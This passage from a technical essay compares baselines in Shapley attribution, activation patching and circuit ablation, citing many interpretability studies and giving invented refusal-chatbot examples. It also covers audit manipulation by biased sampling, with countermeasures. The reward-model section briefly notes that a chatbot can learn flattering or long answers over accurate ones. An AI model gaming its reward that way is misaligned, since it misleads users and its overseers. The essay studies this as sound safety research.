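Independent replacement has the opposite weakness, because it mixes values that never occur together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature independently almost always breaks that relation, so the explanation depends on how the model handles inputs unlike any it has seen.

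In the filter example, the reference data contain no harmless request with an educational framing, (0, 1). Independent replacement still tests that combination when only the framing is known. A second filter could agree with the first on every request in the data but give (0, 1) a score of 1. The value for "framing only" would then rise from 0 to 0.50, and the independent-replacement scores would change from +0.25 and −0.35 to 0 and −0.10. The conditional scores would stay the same.

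In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) produced this effect in a neural network that predicts income from census data. They trained a second version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the second version's overall score for sex was zero under independent replacement. Conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both.

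They also built a test with a known answer. A detector looked for outliers in artificial data with 20 features, and in every outlier the first five features broke the usual pattern. The team counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores. Independent replacement was wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. The mixing created outliers, which the detector then flagged. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors, although the team knew the exact distributions, an advantage that analysts of real data don't have.

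Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the filter's developers record a third feature that is always identical to the framing. The filter has not changed, but the conditional score for the subject falls from 0.05 to 0.033, and the framing and its copy get −0.067 each, a total smaller in magnitude than the framing's original −0.15. If one of two such features is legally sensitive and the other is not, two fairness audits of the same model can report different numbers depending on which features they list.

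They also question whether the average is the right contrast. Averaging over a dataset explains why the output was f(x) rather than the average output, which may not be an outcome anyone expected. For example, the filter's average score is 0.10, but no request ever receives that score.

### Matching the rule to the question

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to Kumar and colleagues that both rules are sound if analysts use independent replacement to describe the model and conditional replacement to describe the information in the data.

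For the first purpose, they used a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by one rule or the other and set the top-ranked features to their average values. Using the independent ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent score is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures.

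The second example is more informative. It combined real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores identified more of those 40 genes. The model used only a few genes from groups that vary together, and conditional scores spread the credit across each group, including some of the relevant genes the model had not used.

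Their distinction also clarifies the census example, where a score of zero for sex may be right if the question is whether the network responds to that entry, but is misleading if the question is whether its predictions still vary with sex through other features. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, takes a similar view of the independent, conditional and causal rules, calling each "the right answer to a different question".

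Researchers have not settled on a common practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the independent version as dominant in recent research and in the most widely used software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) develops the conditional version but calls the choice unsettled. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that keeps the intervention on the model's inputs but limits it to realistic combinations. A reader who sees only the term "SHAP values" therefore cannot tell which version the analyst used.

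### Replacing words in text

When the features are words, a replacement word can itself be evidence. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) compares independent and conditional replacement on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models fine-tuned to classify text. In one example, BERT correctly labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot", conditional replacement keeps some of the other words and has a language model write the rest. BERT gives one result, "practice is fun but brief", a 51% probability of being negative, compared with 3% for "plot is fun but brief". So "plot" seems to make the review much less negative, but only because "practice" makes it more negative.

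As a remedy, Lu gives less weight to replacement words that, on their own, make the classifier confident of a label. This resembles Tan's maximum-entropy baseline for integrated gradients. The table shows how far BERT's probability for its chosen label fell in a deletion test, when Lu replaced the top-scoring 20% of words with padding (a larger fall is better).

| Replacement rule | Movie reviews | Voice-assistant requests | Newsgroup posts |
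|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.471 |
| Conditional | 0.352 | 0.232 | 0.530 |
| Independent, reweighted | 0.553 | 0.332 | 0.701 |
| Conditional, reweighted | 0.464 | 0.310 | 0.595 |

Neither rule did better in every case, and reweighting made a bigger difference than the choice between them. Conditional replacement improved when the model writing the replacements had trained on the same kind of text, so part of its weakness came from poor replacements. Deleting the words instead of padding them gave similar results. With reweighting, the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the difference in output, which is one of the main reasons for using Shapley values.

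Human judgement did not show which rule was better. On movie reviews, a researcher's ranking of the words correlated at only about 0.1 with either standard rule, but at 0.71 with a ranking by GPT-4. People may agree on which words should matter without knowing which ones the classifier used.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and says this avoids off-distribution artefacts, but most chatbots were never trained with such a token. Chatbots' answers also vary from run to run, so v(S) becomes an average over samples. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of Shapley's conditions can then fail. For example, a word with no effect may get a non-zero score by chance.

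### How a chosen reference sample can mislead an audit

A company under audit may not want accurate scores, and independent replacement lets whoever supplies the reference data influence them. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers a company whose model gives one group better outcomes than another. The company says legitimate factors explain the gap. The auditor checks this with Shapley values, using one group as the inputs and the other as the reference, so that the scores add up to the gap in average outcomes. A large score for the sensitive feature would mean the model relies on it directly.

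For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of its records. The researchers showed that it can choose the sample to make the sensitive feature look less important, without altering the records or the model. They tried this 46 times on four standard datasets, with samples of 200 records. The sensitive feature's score typically shrank by about 90% on data about reoffending and bank marketing, and by about 50% on data about income and local crime. In one income example, gender went from having the most negative score to the sixth most negative.

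The auditor had the model's outputs for all the records and tested whether the outputs in the sample looked like a random draw from the full set. These tests consistently missed the manipulation. The auditor could also rerun SHAP on the sample and get the company's numbers, but this would only confirm the arithmetic, not show how the company chose the records.

The two-feature filter shows why checking outputs isn't enough. Suppose its developer replaces all the ordinary (0, 0) requests in the reference data with framed dangerous ones, leaving 10% (1, 0) and 90% (1, 1). Still, 10% of the requests score 1 and 90% score 0, so the outputs look the same. But the framing's attribution shrinks from −0.35 to −0.10, and the subject's from +0.25 to 0. An auditor who saw the inputs would notice that the ordinary requests were missing.

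Laberge and colleagues' main experiments hid one sensitive feature at a time, used tabular data rather than text, and covered only independent replacement. They believe the same vulnerability affects explanations about safety and security, but did not test this. A developer might have a similar opportunity to manipulate an explanation if it used Shapley values to show that a misuse filter does not depend on a user's claimed profession, and chose the reference conversations itself.

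Auditors can remove much of that opportunity by drawing the reference sample themselves from the full set of records, working on the developer's own systems if the records can't be shared for privacy reasons. They should also change the sensitive feature directly and see whether the output changes, since that test needs no reference sample. It will not detect reliance on other features that stand in for the sensitive one, so a model that passes may still need a conditional analysis.

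## Choosing between noise and counterfactual prompts in activation patching

Activation patching assigns credit to parts of a model by copying an activation from one run into another. Like integrated gradients and Shapley values, which assign credit to parts of the input, it requires the analyst to choose a baseline, in this case the input for the second run. Researchers mostly use either the same prompt with random noise added or a slightly different prompt.

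Take an invented chatbot that refuses "How do I pick the lock on her door?" but answers "How do I pick the lock on my door?" An analyst who wants to know which parts of the model produce the refusal runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the "her" question, and the analyst saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered version of the question that no longer leads to a clear refusal.
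3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered version again, but the analyst overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, where a logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability. Here the analyst would take the logit of a refusing first word, such as "Sorry", and subtract the logit of a complying one, such as "First". A component that raises both words equally cancels out. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts the result on a common scale:

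recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A recovery of 0% means the patch did not change the score, and 100% means it fully restored the clean score. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for many layers, token positions and components, then look more closely at those with the highest recovery.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

An analyst can corrupt a prompt with noise by adding random numbers to the embeddings of its key words. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and are large enough to obscure the information in the embeddings. The analyst can instead make a counterfactual prompt by swapping the key words for similar ones, so the model processes an ordinary sentence with a different answer. The replacements must have the same number of tokens as the originals so that positions in the two runs line up.

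As the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts showed, a counterfactual prompt hides whatever it shares with the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can't find components that recognize political leaders. Adding noise to Merkel's name removes the fact that she is a politician along with everything else about her, so components that use this fact can show an effect.

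The choice of counterfactual therefore determines what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the effect of this choice with a sentence used in many patching studies: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The experiment tests different things depending on which names are changed.

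| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, who comes first | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, who comes second, as Mary did | The answer's identity only |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice | Whether the model registers a repeated name |
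| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names are new and none repeats | Every component involved in the task |

They advise narrow changes for exploring what a component does, and broad ones for checking that a proposed explanation includes every component that matters.

### One attention head, two recoveries

Suppose the analyst of the lock-picking question patches one attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer's attention mechanism. The numbers below are invented. The clean score is 4.0, meaning the refusing word's logit is 4.0 higher than the complying word's.

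| Corruption | Clean score | Corrupted score | Patched score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual ("her" becomes "my") | 4.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 / 8.0 = 37.5% |
| Noise on "her" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 / 3.5 = 5.7% |

An analyst who used the counterfactual prompt would conclude that this head carries much of the information about whose door it is, and might monitor it, while one who used noise would probably discard it as unimportant. The different gaps used as divisors explain only part of the disagreement, since the same patch moved the score by 3.0 in one run and 0.2 in the other.

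The noise result could be too low because the noise may also disrupt the later components that use the head's output.

The counterfactual result could also be too high. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can look like a recovery, because the corrupted run starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. A patch that removed this preference would move the score from −4.0 to 0, a recovery of 50%. In the noised run, the same damage would move the score from 0.5 to 0, a recovery of −14%. The analyst can check for this by looking at the two logits separately. A rise in the logit for "Sorry" is good evidence that the head carries information that favours refusal, while a fall in the logit for "First" could be a real effect or damage.

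### Is the component enough, and is it needed?

So far the analyst has copied clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. (Researchers call these directions "denoising" and "noising", even when the corruption is a counterfactual prompt and involves no noise.)

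The answers can differ. Suppose the corruption switches off two components, A and B, and the analyst patches only A.

| The behaviour requires | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because B is still off | The behaviour stops |
| Either A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still on |

Analysts who test only one direction will therefore miss some components. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a real example of the case in the second row. Restoring part of the second layer's attention brought a model back to full accuracy on a copying task, but removing that attention hardly affected performance because the first layer had already supplied the answer.

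*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) corrupted the input by replacing each galaxy's image with another galaxy's. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run and corrupted activations into the clean run gave consistent results for the model's first block of layers but not for the later ones. Copying any single later block's corrupted contribution into the clean run removed no more than 3.6% of the performance gap between the two runs.

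A component that the model normally relies on can also seem unnecessary. Some language models have backup heads that take over when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such compensation offsets about 70% of the loss. An analyst who measured only the remaining 30% would underestimate the original head's importance.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other components might have been just as able to change the output. Testing in both directions is therefore an easy precaution against overclaiming.

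### Where the noise method came from

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced noise corruption to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, stores facts. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer "Seattle"). They corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of its subject, here the Space Needle. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they averaged the results over ten random draws. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

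Next they restored one activation at a time. Apart from unsurprising effects just before the answer, the largest effects came from restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject. Restoring the one at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

They then tested each layer's attention separately from its MLP, a small network that processes each position on its own. Restoring MLP outputs over ten consecutive layers gained up to 6.6 points at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and used this idea to design a method for editing facts.

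Meng and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the corruption. They tried adding noise to an extra token after the subject, matching the noise to the spread of real embeddings, and drawing it from a uniform instead of a Gaussian distribution. The pattern held each time, but every variation used noise, so these checks could not establish whether it would hold with another kind of corruption.

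### What Zhang and Nanda found

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with counterfactual prompts on five tasks. For facts, they built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". For the John and Mary task, they either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to it, and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

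In another task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45, and the counterfactual prompt replaces 45 with 01. The remaining tasks are filling in the documentation of a Python function and doing simple arithmetic.

The table gives Zhang and Nanda's results, measured by logit difference. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number, so 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

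| Task and model | Counterfactual prompt | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-2 XL | Much weaker peak in the middle MLP layers | Clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 help; 10.7 and 11.10 hurt | The same heads, plus 3.0, which helps |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 help | Heads 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1 and 10.4 help; 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 hurt |
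| Python documentation, four-layer model | 7 detections | 14 detections, 4 of them the same |
| Addition and subtraction, GPT-J | Peak in the MLP layers up to four times as sharp | Flatter |

For facts, changing the kind of baseline removed most of the peak that had supported Meng and colleagues' claim about the middle layers. The peak also depended on restoring several MLP layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored one at a time, they found little or no peak in the middle layers with either corruption. They did not call the original result an illusion. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since the two corruptions gave nearly the same result for multiplication.

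The year task gives a partial check on which baseline is right. Earlier studies using more elaborate methods had identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Patching with the counterfactual prompt identified all four, while patching with noise identified two.

On the John and Mary task, noise and the counterfactual prompt give almost the same results, but only because the table uses the logit difference. When the measure was the probability of the right name, noise missed heads 8.10 and 9.9, which the counterfactual prompt found, and flagged head 0.10 as harmful. The counterfactual prompt missed head 11.10, which does hurt performance. The prompt had already cut the probability of "Mary" to 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most three percentage points. Noise left the probability at 13%, so it had more room to fall.

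The results can depend as much on which word the analyst corrupts as on how the analyst corrupts it. Earlier research had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of them, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three in five of the six combinations of corruption method and measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices.

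They suspected that noise pushes the model off-distribution, and gave three pieces of evidence from the John and Mary task:

- Head 0.10 normally helps by marking that "John" has appeared before. Its attention to the earlier "John" largely disappears under noise, which may explain why patching gave its effect the wrong sign.
- On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. The counterfactual prompt keeps this pattern with the names exchanged. Noise leaves them split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.
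- Another group of heads largely controls the name movers. Restoring the clean activations of this group in the counterfactual run brought back the whole logit difference (a recovery of 1.04, where 1 is complete). In the noised run, recovery was only 0.49.

The split attention is weak evidence by itself, because a model without information about which name appeared twice might divide its attention between the two names even if everything else were working normally. The failed restoration is more convincing, because the name movers didn't return to normal even though the restored heads should have supplied the missing information. Zhang and Nanda speculate that corrupted information was also reaching the name movers by other routes, but they call their evidence tentative.

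*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends using counterfactual prompts whenever possible, with noise as a fallback when no similar word exists or the tokens can't be lined up. The study covered models of up to six billion parameters and tested only patching clean activations into a corrupted run.

### What later work has found

The disagreement also appears in models that handle images. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) compares noise with pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy on grass and a goat on grass. Patching with the picture pairs identified the middle MLP layers as important in two vision-language models, while patching with noise identified only the last ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider noise unreliable, partly because other studies also emphasise middle layers. That argument would be stronger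 if they had known in advance which layers mattered.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three corruptions that remove all content from the picture, replacing it with a noised, black or white image. On two kinds of task, patching restored the right answer in about 95% to 97% of cases with any of the three. On recognition tasks the rate was 82% with noise and 92% with black or white. The type of empty picture therefore made little difference, much as the checks by Meng and colleagues showed for types of noise. The experiment did not include a counterfactual picture, so it doesn't show whether one would give different results.

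Even with a counterfactual prompt, patching can push the model outside its normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how patching part of an activation can create one that the model would never produce. Suppose the normal activations for some category fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Independent replacement in Shapley attribution has the same flaw, since it also combines real values that don't occur together.

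Such a combination may be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the output the analyst expected, which would seem to confirm the hypothesis. Grant and colleagues built artificial networks in which this happens. They also found that three common types of intervention produced unnatural activations in real models, but this doesn't show that the resulting explanations were wrong.

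A corrupted run may also contain more information than the analyst assumes. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the models often still gave the right answer. Small models trained only on undamaged number sequences could also handle damaged ones. At the first layer of one small model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the undamaged positions had the larger effect, because the information had moved there. An analyst who patched only the damaged positions in later layers would see almost no effect.

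If the noise is slightly too weak, the model may still work out the right answer. The clean and corrupted scores are then close together, which makes the recovery formula unstable. With a clean score of 4.0 and a corrupted score of 3.9, a patch that raises the score by 0.1 has a recovery of 100%. Analysts therefore need to report the two scores as well as the recovery. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, uses noise of the same strength as Meng and colleagues did and limits extreme recoveries because some of its gaps between clean and corrupted scores are close to zero.

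Researchers still use noise despite the advice against it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to locate facts in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. But counterfactual prompts are now common, and Lincroft and colleagues use a pair of natural prompts to teach patching to non-experts.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) shows how to guard against several of these problems at once. It patches three language models in both directions, on 512 questions not used to choose where to patch. As a control, it replaces the copied activation with a random change of the same size and adjusts the measured effect for the control's result. This helps with the problem in the lock-picking example, because a patch that works only by damaging the model should do little better than a random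 one.

### Preferred and rejected answers in reward models

A reward model gives a single score to each answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If flattery or length raises the score more than accuracy does, the chatbot can learn to write flattering or long answers at the expense of accuracy, so safety researchers want to know what the score depends on.

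Preference pairs seem to provide ready-made inputs for patching. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input. It can patch in both directions, and it doesn't need a logit difference because a reward model outputs a single number.

Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using one pair of preferred and rejected answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. On the helpfulness pair, copying the first layer's MLP output from the rejected answer into Skywork's run on the preferred one changed the score by 30.31. When Nadaf split the score difference into each component's contribution, the last layer's MLP contributed most, but patching it had almost no effect. Nadaf's explanation is that the model can compensate for losing a late component but not an early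 one.

Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the average difference between Skywork's scores for the preferred and rejected answers was only 6.4. The early patch changed the score by almost five times that amount. A patch that merely transferred what makes one answer worse than the other should not usually have such a large effect, so this one more likely disrupted the model's processing of the text.

The library's way of lining up the answers makes this plausible. It copies activations position by position until the shorter answer ends, so the activation for the 40th token of one answer goes to the 40th position in the other, even if the words there are unrelated. Nadaf considers this approach right when two answers share a prompt, but it lines up only the prompt correctly. The mismatch matters most in early layers, where an activation still depends heavily on the word at its own position. Zhang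 and Nanda also found that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 had a large effect whatever the task, so a large effect there is weak evidence about preference.

Preferred and rejected answers differ in many ways at once, so better alignment would solve only part of the problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) measures differences in length, capitalised words, refusal and other surface features across 74,508 preference pairs. Length can strongly influence what a reward model learns. In a single run that retrained a model with the pairs weighted by length alone, accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, while accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 46.3%.

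Length is not always a problem. *PIKA* (2025) examined five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and found that the preferred answers were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones, with a modest correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. But even two answers of equal length can differ in accuracy, tone, structure and word choice. Patching between them shows where the model processes some of these differences, but not which difference affected the score.

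Patching also misses any computation that is the same for both answers. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found only small differences between neuron activations on preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that mostly the same neurons process both. A neuron that detects politeness could be important to the score, yet a patch between two polite answers would not reveal it.

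An analyst can avoid much of this by editing one answer instead of using two that were written separately. To study factual accuracy, for example, the analyst could change "Canberra" to "Sydney" in an answer about Australia's capital, if the two words have the same number of tokens. The two versions would then match at every other position, so they would have the same length, tone and structure. The result would apply only to this kind of error, so studying flattery or needless refusal would require separate edits.

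Nadaf's library already includes a few pairs designed to differ in a single trait, such as confidence or flattery, but it has at most three per trait and uses them to compare scores. It also has an optional check, based on work by Grant and colleagues, that flags patched activations that are far from those the model produces on ordinary preference data.

For pairs that an analyst can't edit, patching between two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores would be a useful control. If the first layer's MLP still changed the score by 30, the effect would be unrelated to which answer people preferred.

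## Choosing replacement values when testing a circuit

Activation patching often tests one component at a time. Once researchers have found several components that seem to matter, they may propose that these form a circuit, a subset of the model that carries out some behaviour. To test the proposal, they run the model on an ordinary prompt, let the circuit work as usual, and replace the output of everything else. If the behaviour survives, they call the circuit faithful. When a logit difference measures the behaviour, the usual score is

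faithfulness = (logit difference with only the circuit working / logit difference of the full model) × 100%.

At 100%, the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. The score can also exceed 100% or fall below zero. (Some researchers first subtract the score of a fully corrupted run from both numbers, as in the recovery formula for patching.)

Copying the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run is a weaker test than replacing all activations outside the circuit. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the answer through other components. Replacing the outside activations blocks those routes, but the analyst has to choose the replacement values, which are the test's baseline.

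### Four kinds of ablation

| Ablation | Replacement for a component's activation | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing the component computed |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | Whatever is the same for every prompt in the set |
| Resample | Its activation on one other prompt | Whatever the two prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the model the lowest loss | Nothing about the particular prompt, but any fixed value that helps the model |

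Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement value. A component may add roughly the same amount on every prompt, and later components may depend on receiving it. Zero ablation removes that fixed amount along with the rest of the component's output, which can push the later components off-distribution.

Mean and resample ablation usually keep the model closer to its normal range, but a mean activation, like an average input, may never occur in practice.

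A simplified version of the lock-picking chatbot, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. This version has two components. The first measures how strongly a message asks for help with something risky. It outputs 4 for "her door", 2 for "my door" and an average of 0.4 over ordinary conversations. The second detects whose door it is and multiplies the first component's output by 1 for "her" or −1 for "my". This product is the refusal score, which is 4 for "her door" and −2 for "my door".

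Suppose an analyst proposes the second component as the circuit and tests it on the "her" question.

| Replacement for the first component | Value | Refusal score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean over ordinary conversations | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Resample from the "my" question | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Mean over the two questions | 3 | 3 | 75% |
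| Optimal constant for the two questions | 3 | 3 | 75% |

(The loss for the optimal constant is the squared distance from the full model's scores, added up over both questions.)

Every row tests the same circuit. Zero ablation shows that the second component can't produce a refusal by itself. Using the mean over the two questions instead shows that this component accounts for most of the refusal once something else has established that the user wants to pick a lock. The two means differ only in the prompts averaged, but one gives a score more than seven times as high as the other.

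### The indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues varied the ablation for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that performs the indirect-object task, the John and Mary task described earlier. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a faithfulness of 87% when they replaced the components outside the circuit with means over sentences that followed the same templates but used three different names. They had about seven sentences per template.

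Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation, using sentences of the same three-name kind, gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole components, but not when they replaced individual connections between components. Under mean ablation, faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences.

These two results may have the same cause. Resampling is equivalent to averaging over a single sentence, so the replacement still contains information about that sentence's names, which could interfere with the circuit's output. Averaging over more sentences reduces each name's contribution.

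The score also depended on other details of the method. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised it, while replacing activations at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out, lowered it. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a circuit with a good average score can still do badly on many sentences.

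The type of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation therefore leaves this information intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection has to be in the circuit.

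An earlier evaluation compared the results of three automatic circuit-finding methods with the correct circuit under zero ablation, even though the methods themselves used or approximated resample ablation. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuit under resample ablation, and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

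They conclude that the algorithm a circuit must perform depends on the ablation: "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In the indirect-object task, zero ablation requires the circuit to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Mean ablation over sentences where the next word is always a name already supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to predict which one. Either test is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "87% faithful" can't tell which task the circuit performed.

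### How often the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so a replacement that lowers every score equally would do little harm. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the ranking is reliable. They started with 14 reference circuits. Four came from published analyses of language models, and ten from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms. They made rivals of the same size by randomly swapping between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. (In most of the tasks, the units they swapped were connections.)

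Each circuit's quality was how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 test prompts. For a task that requires a later year as the answer, quality was the number of correct answers instead. Faithfulness under each ablation was based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 separate prompts. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with lower quality had higher faithfulness.

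The table shows how often this happened when they compared a published circuit with an altered version.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Later year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Python documentation | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronyms | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

Mean ablation did much worse than zero ablation on the indirect-object task and much better on the later-year task, so neither is safer in general. The gap on the indirect-object task also depends on which circuits are compared. For pairs of altered circuits, the rates were 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation.

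Resampling has the best record overall, but the study's design favours it because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure quality. They had no independent measure of how well a circuit matched the real mechanism, and they acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the model without working the same way. The figures are therefore best read as measuring disagreement with a resampling test.

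For pairs of altered circuits on the four published tasks, following a misleading score lowered quality by a median of 1 percentage point under resampling, 3 under mean ablation and 14 under zero ablation. Misranking was more common among circuits that automatic methods had found for those tasks, at 18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2% of pairs respectively.

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still take input from components outside it, so replacing the outside components' values changes the circuit's inputs. In the chatbot example, the second component received 0 instead of 4. A worse circuit can score higher because it happens to perform better with the replacement values.

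To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the errors. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may have contained information the circuit could not have computed. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals can reverse any ranking.

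### A finding that survived a change of ablation

Li and Subramani studied two other properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and school science questions.

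For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the top-scoring 10% of components. They scored the components with a fast approximation to activation patching, either EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients inside the model, or RelP, which uses a modified gradient. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. The researchers then removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which is the reverse of a faithfulness test.

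Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 3.9% for circuits made of individual neurons. However, the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. The next table gives the additional loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

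| Circuit units and selection method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
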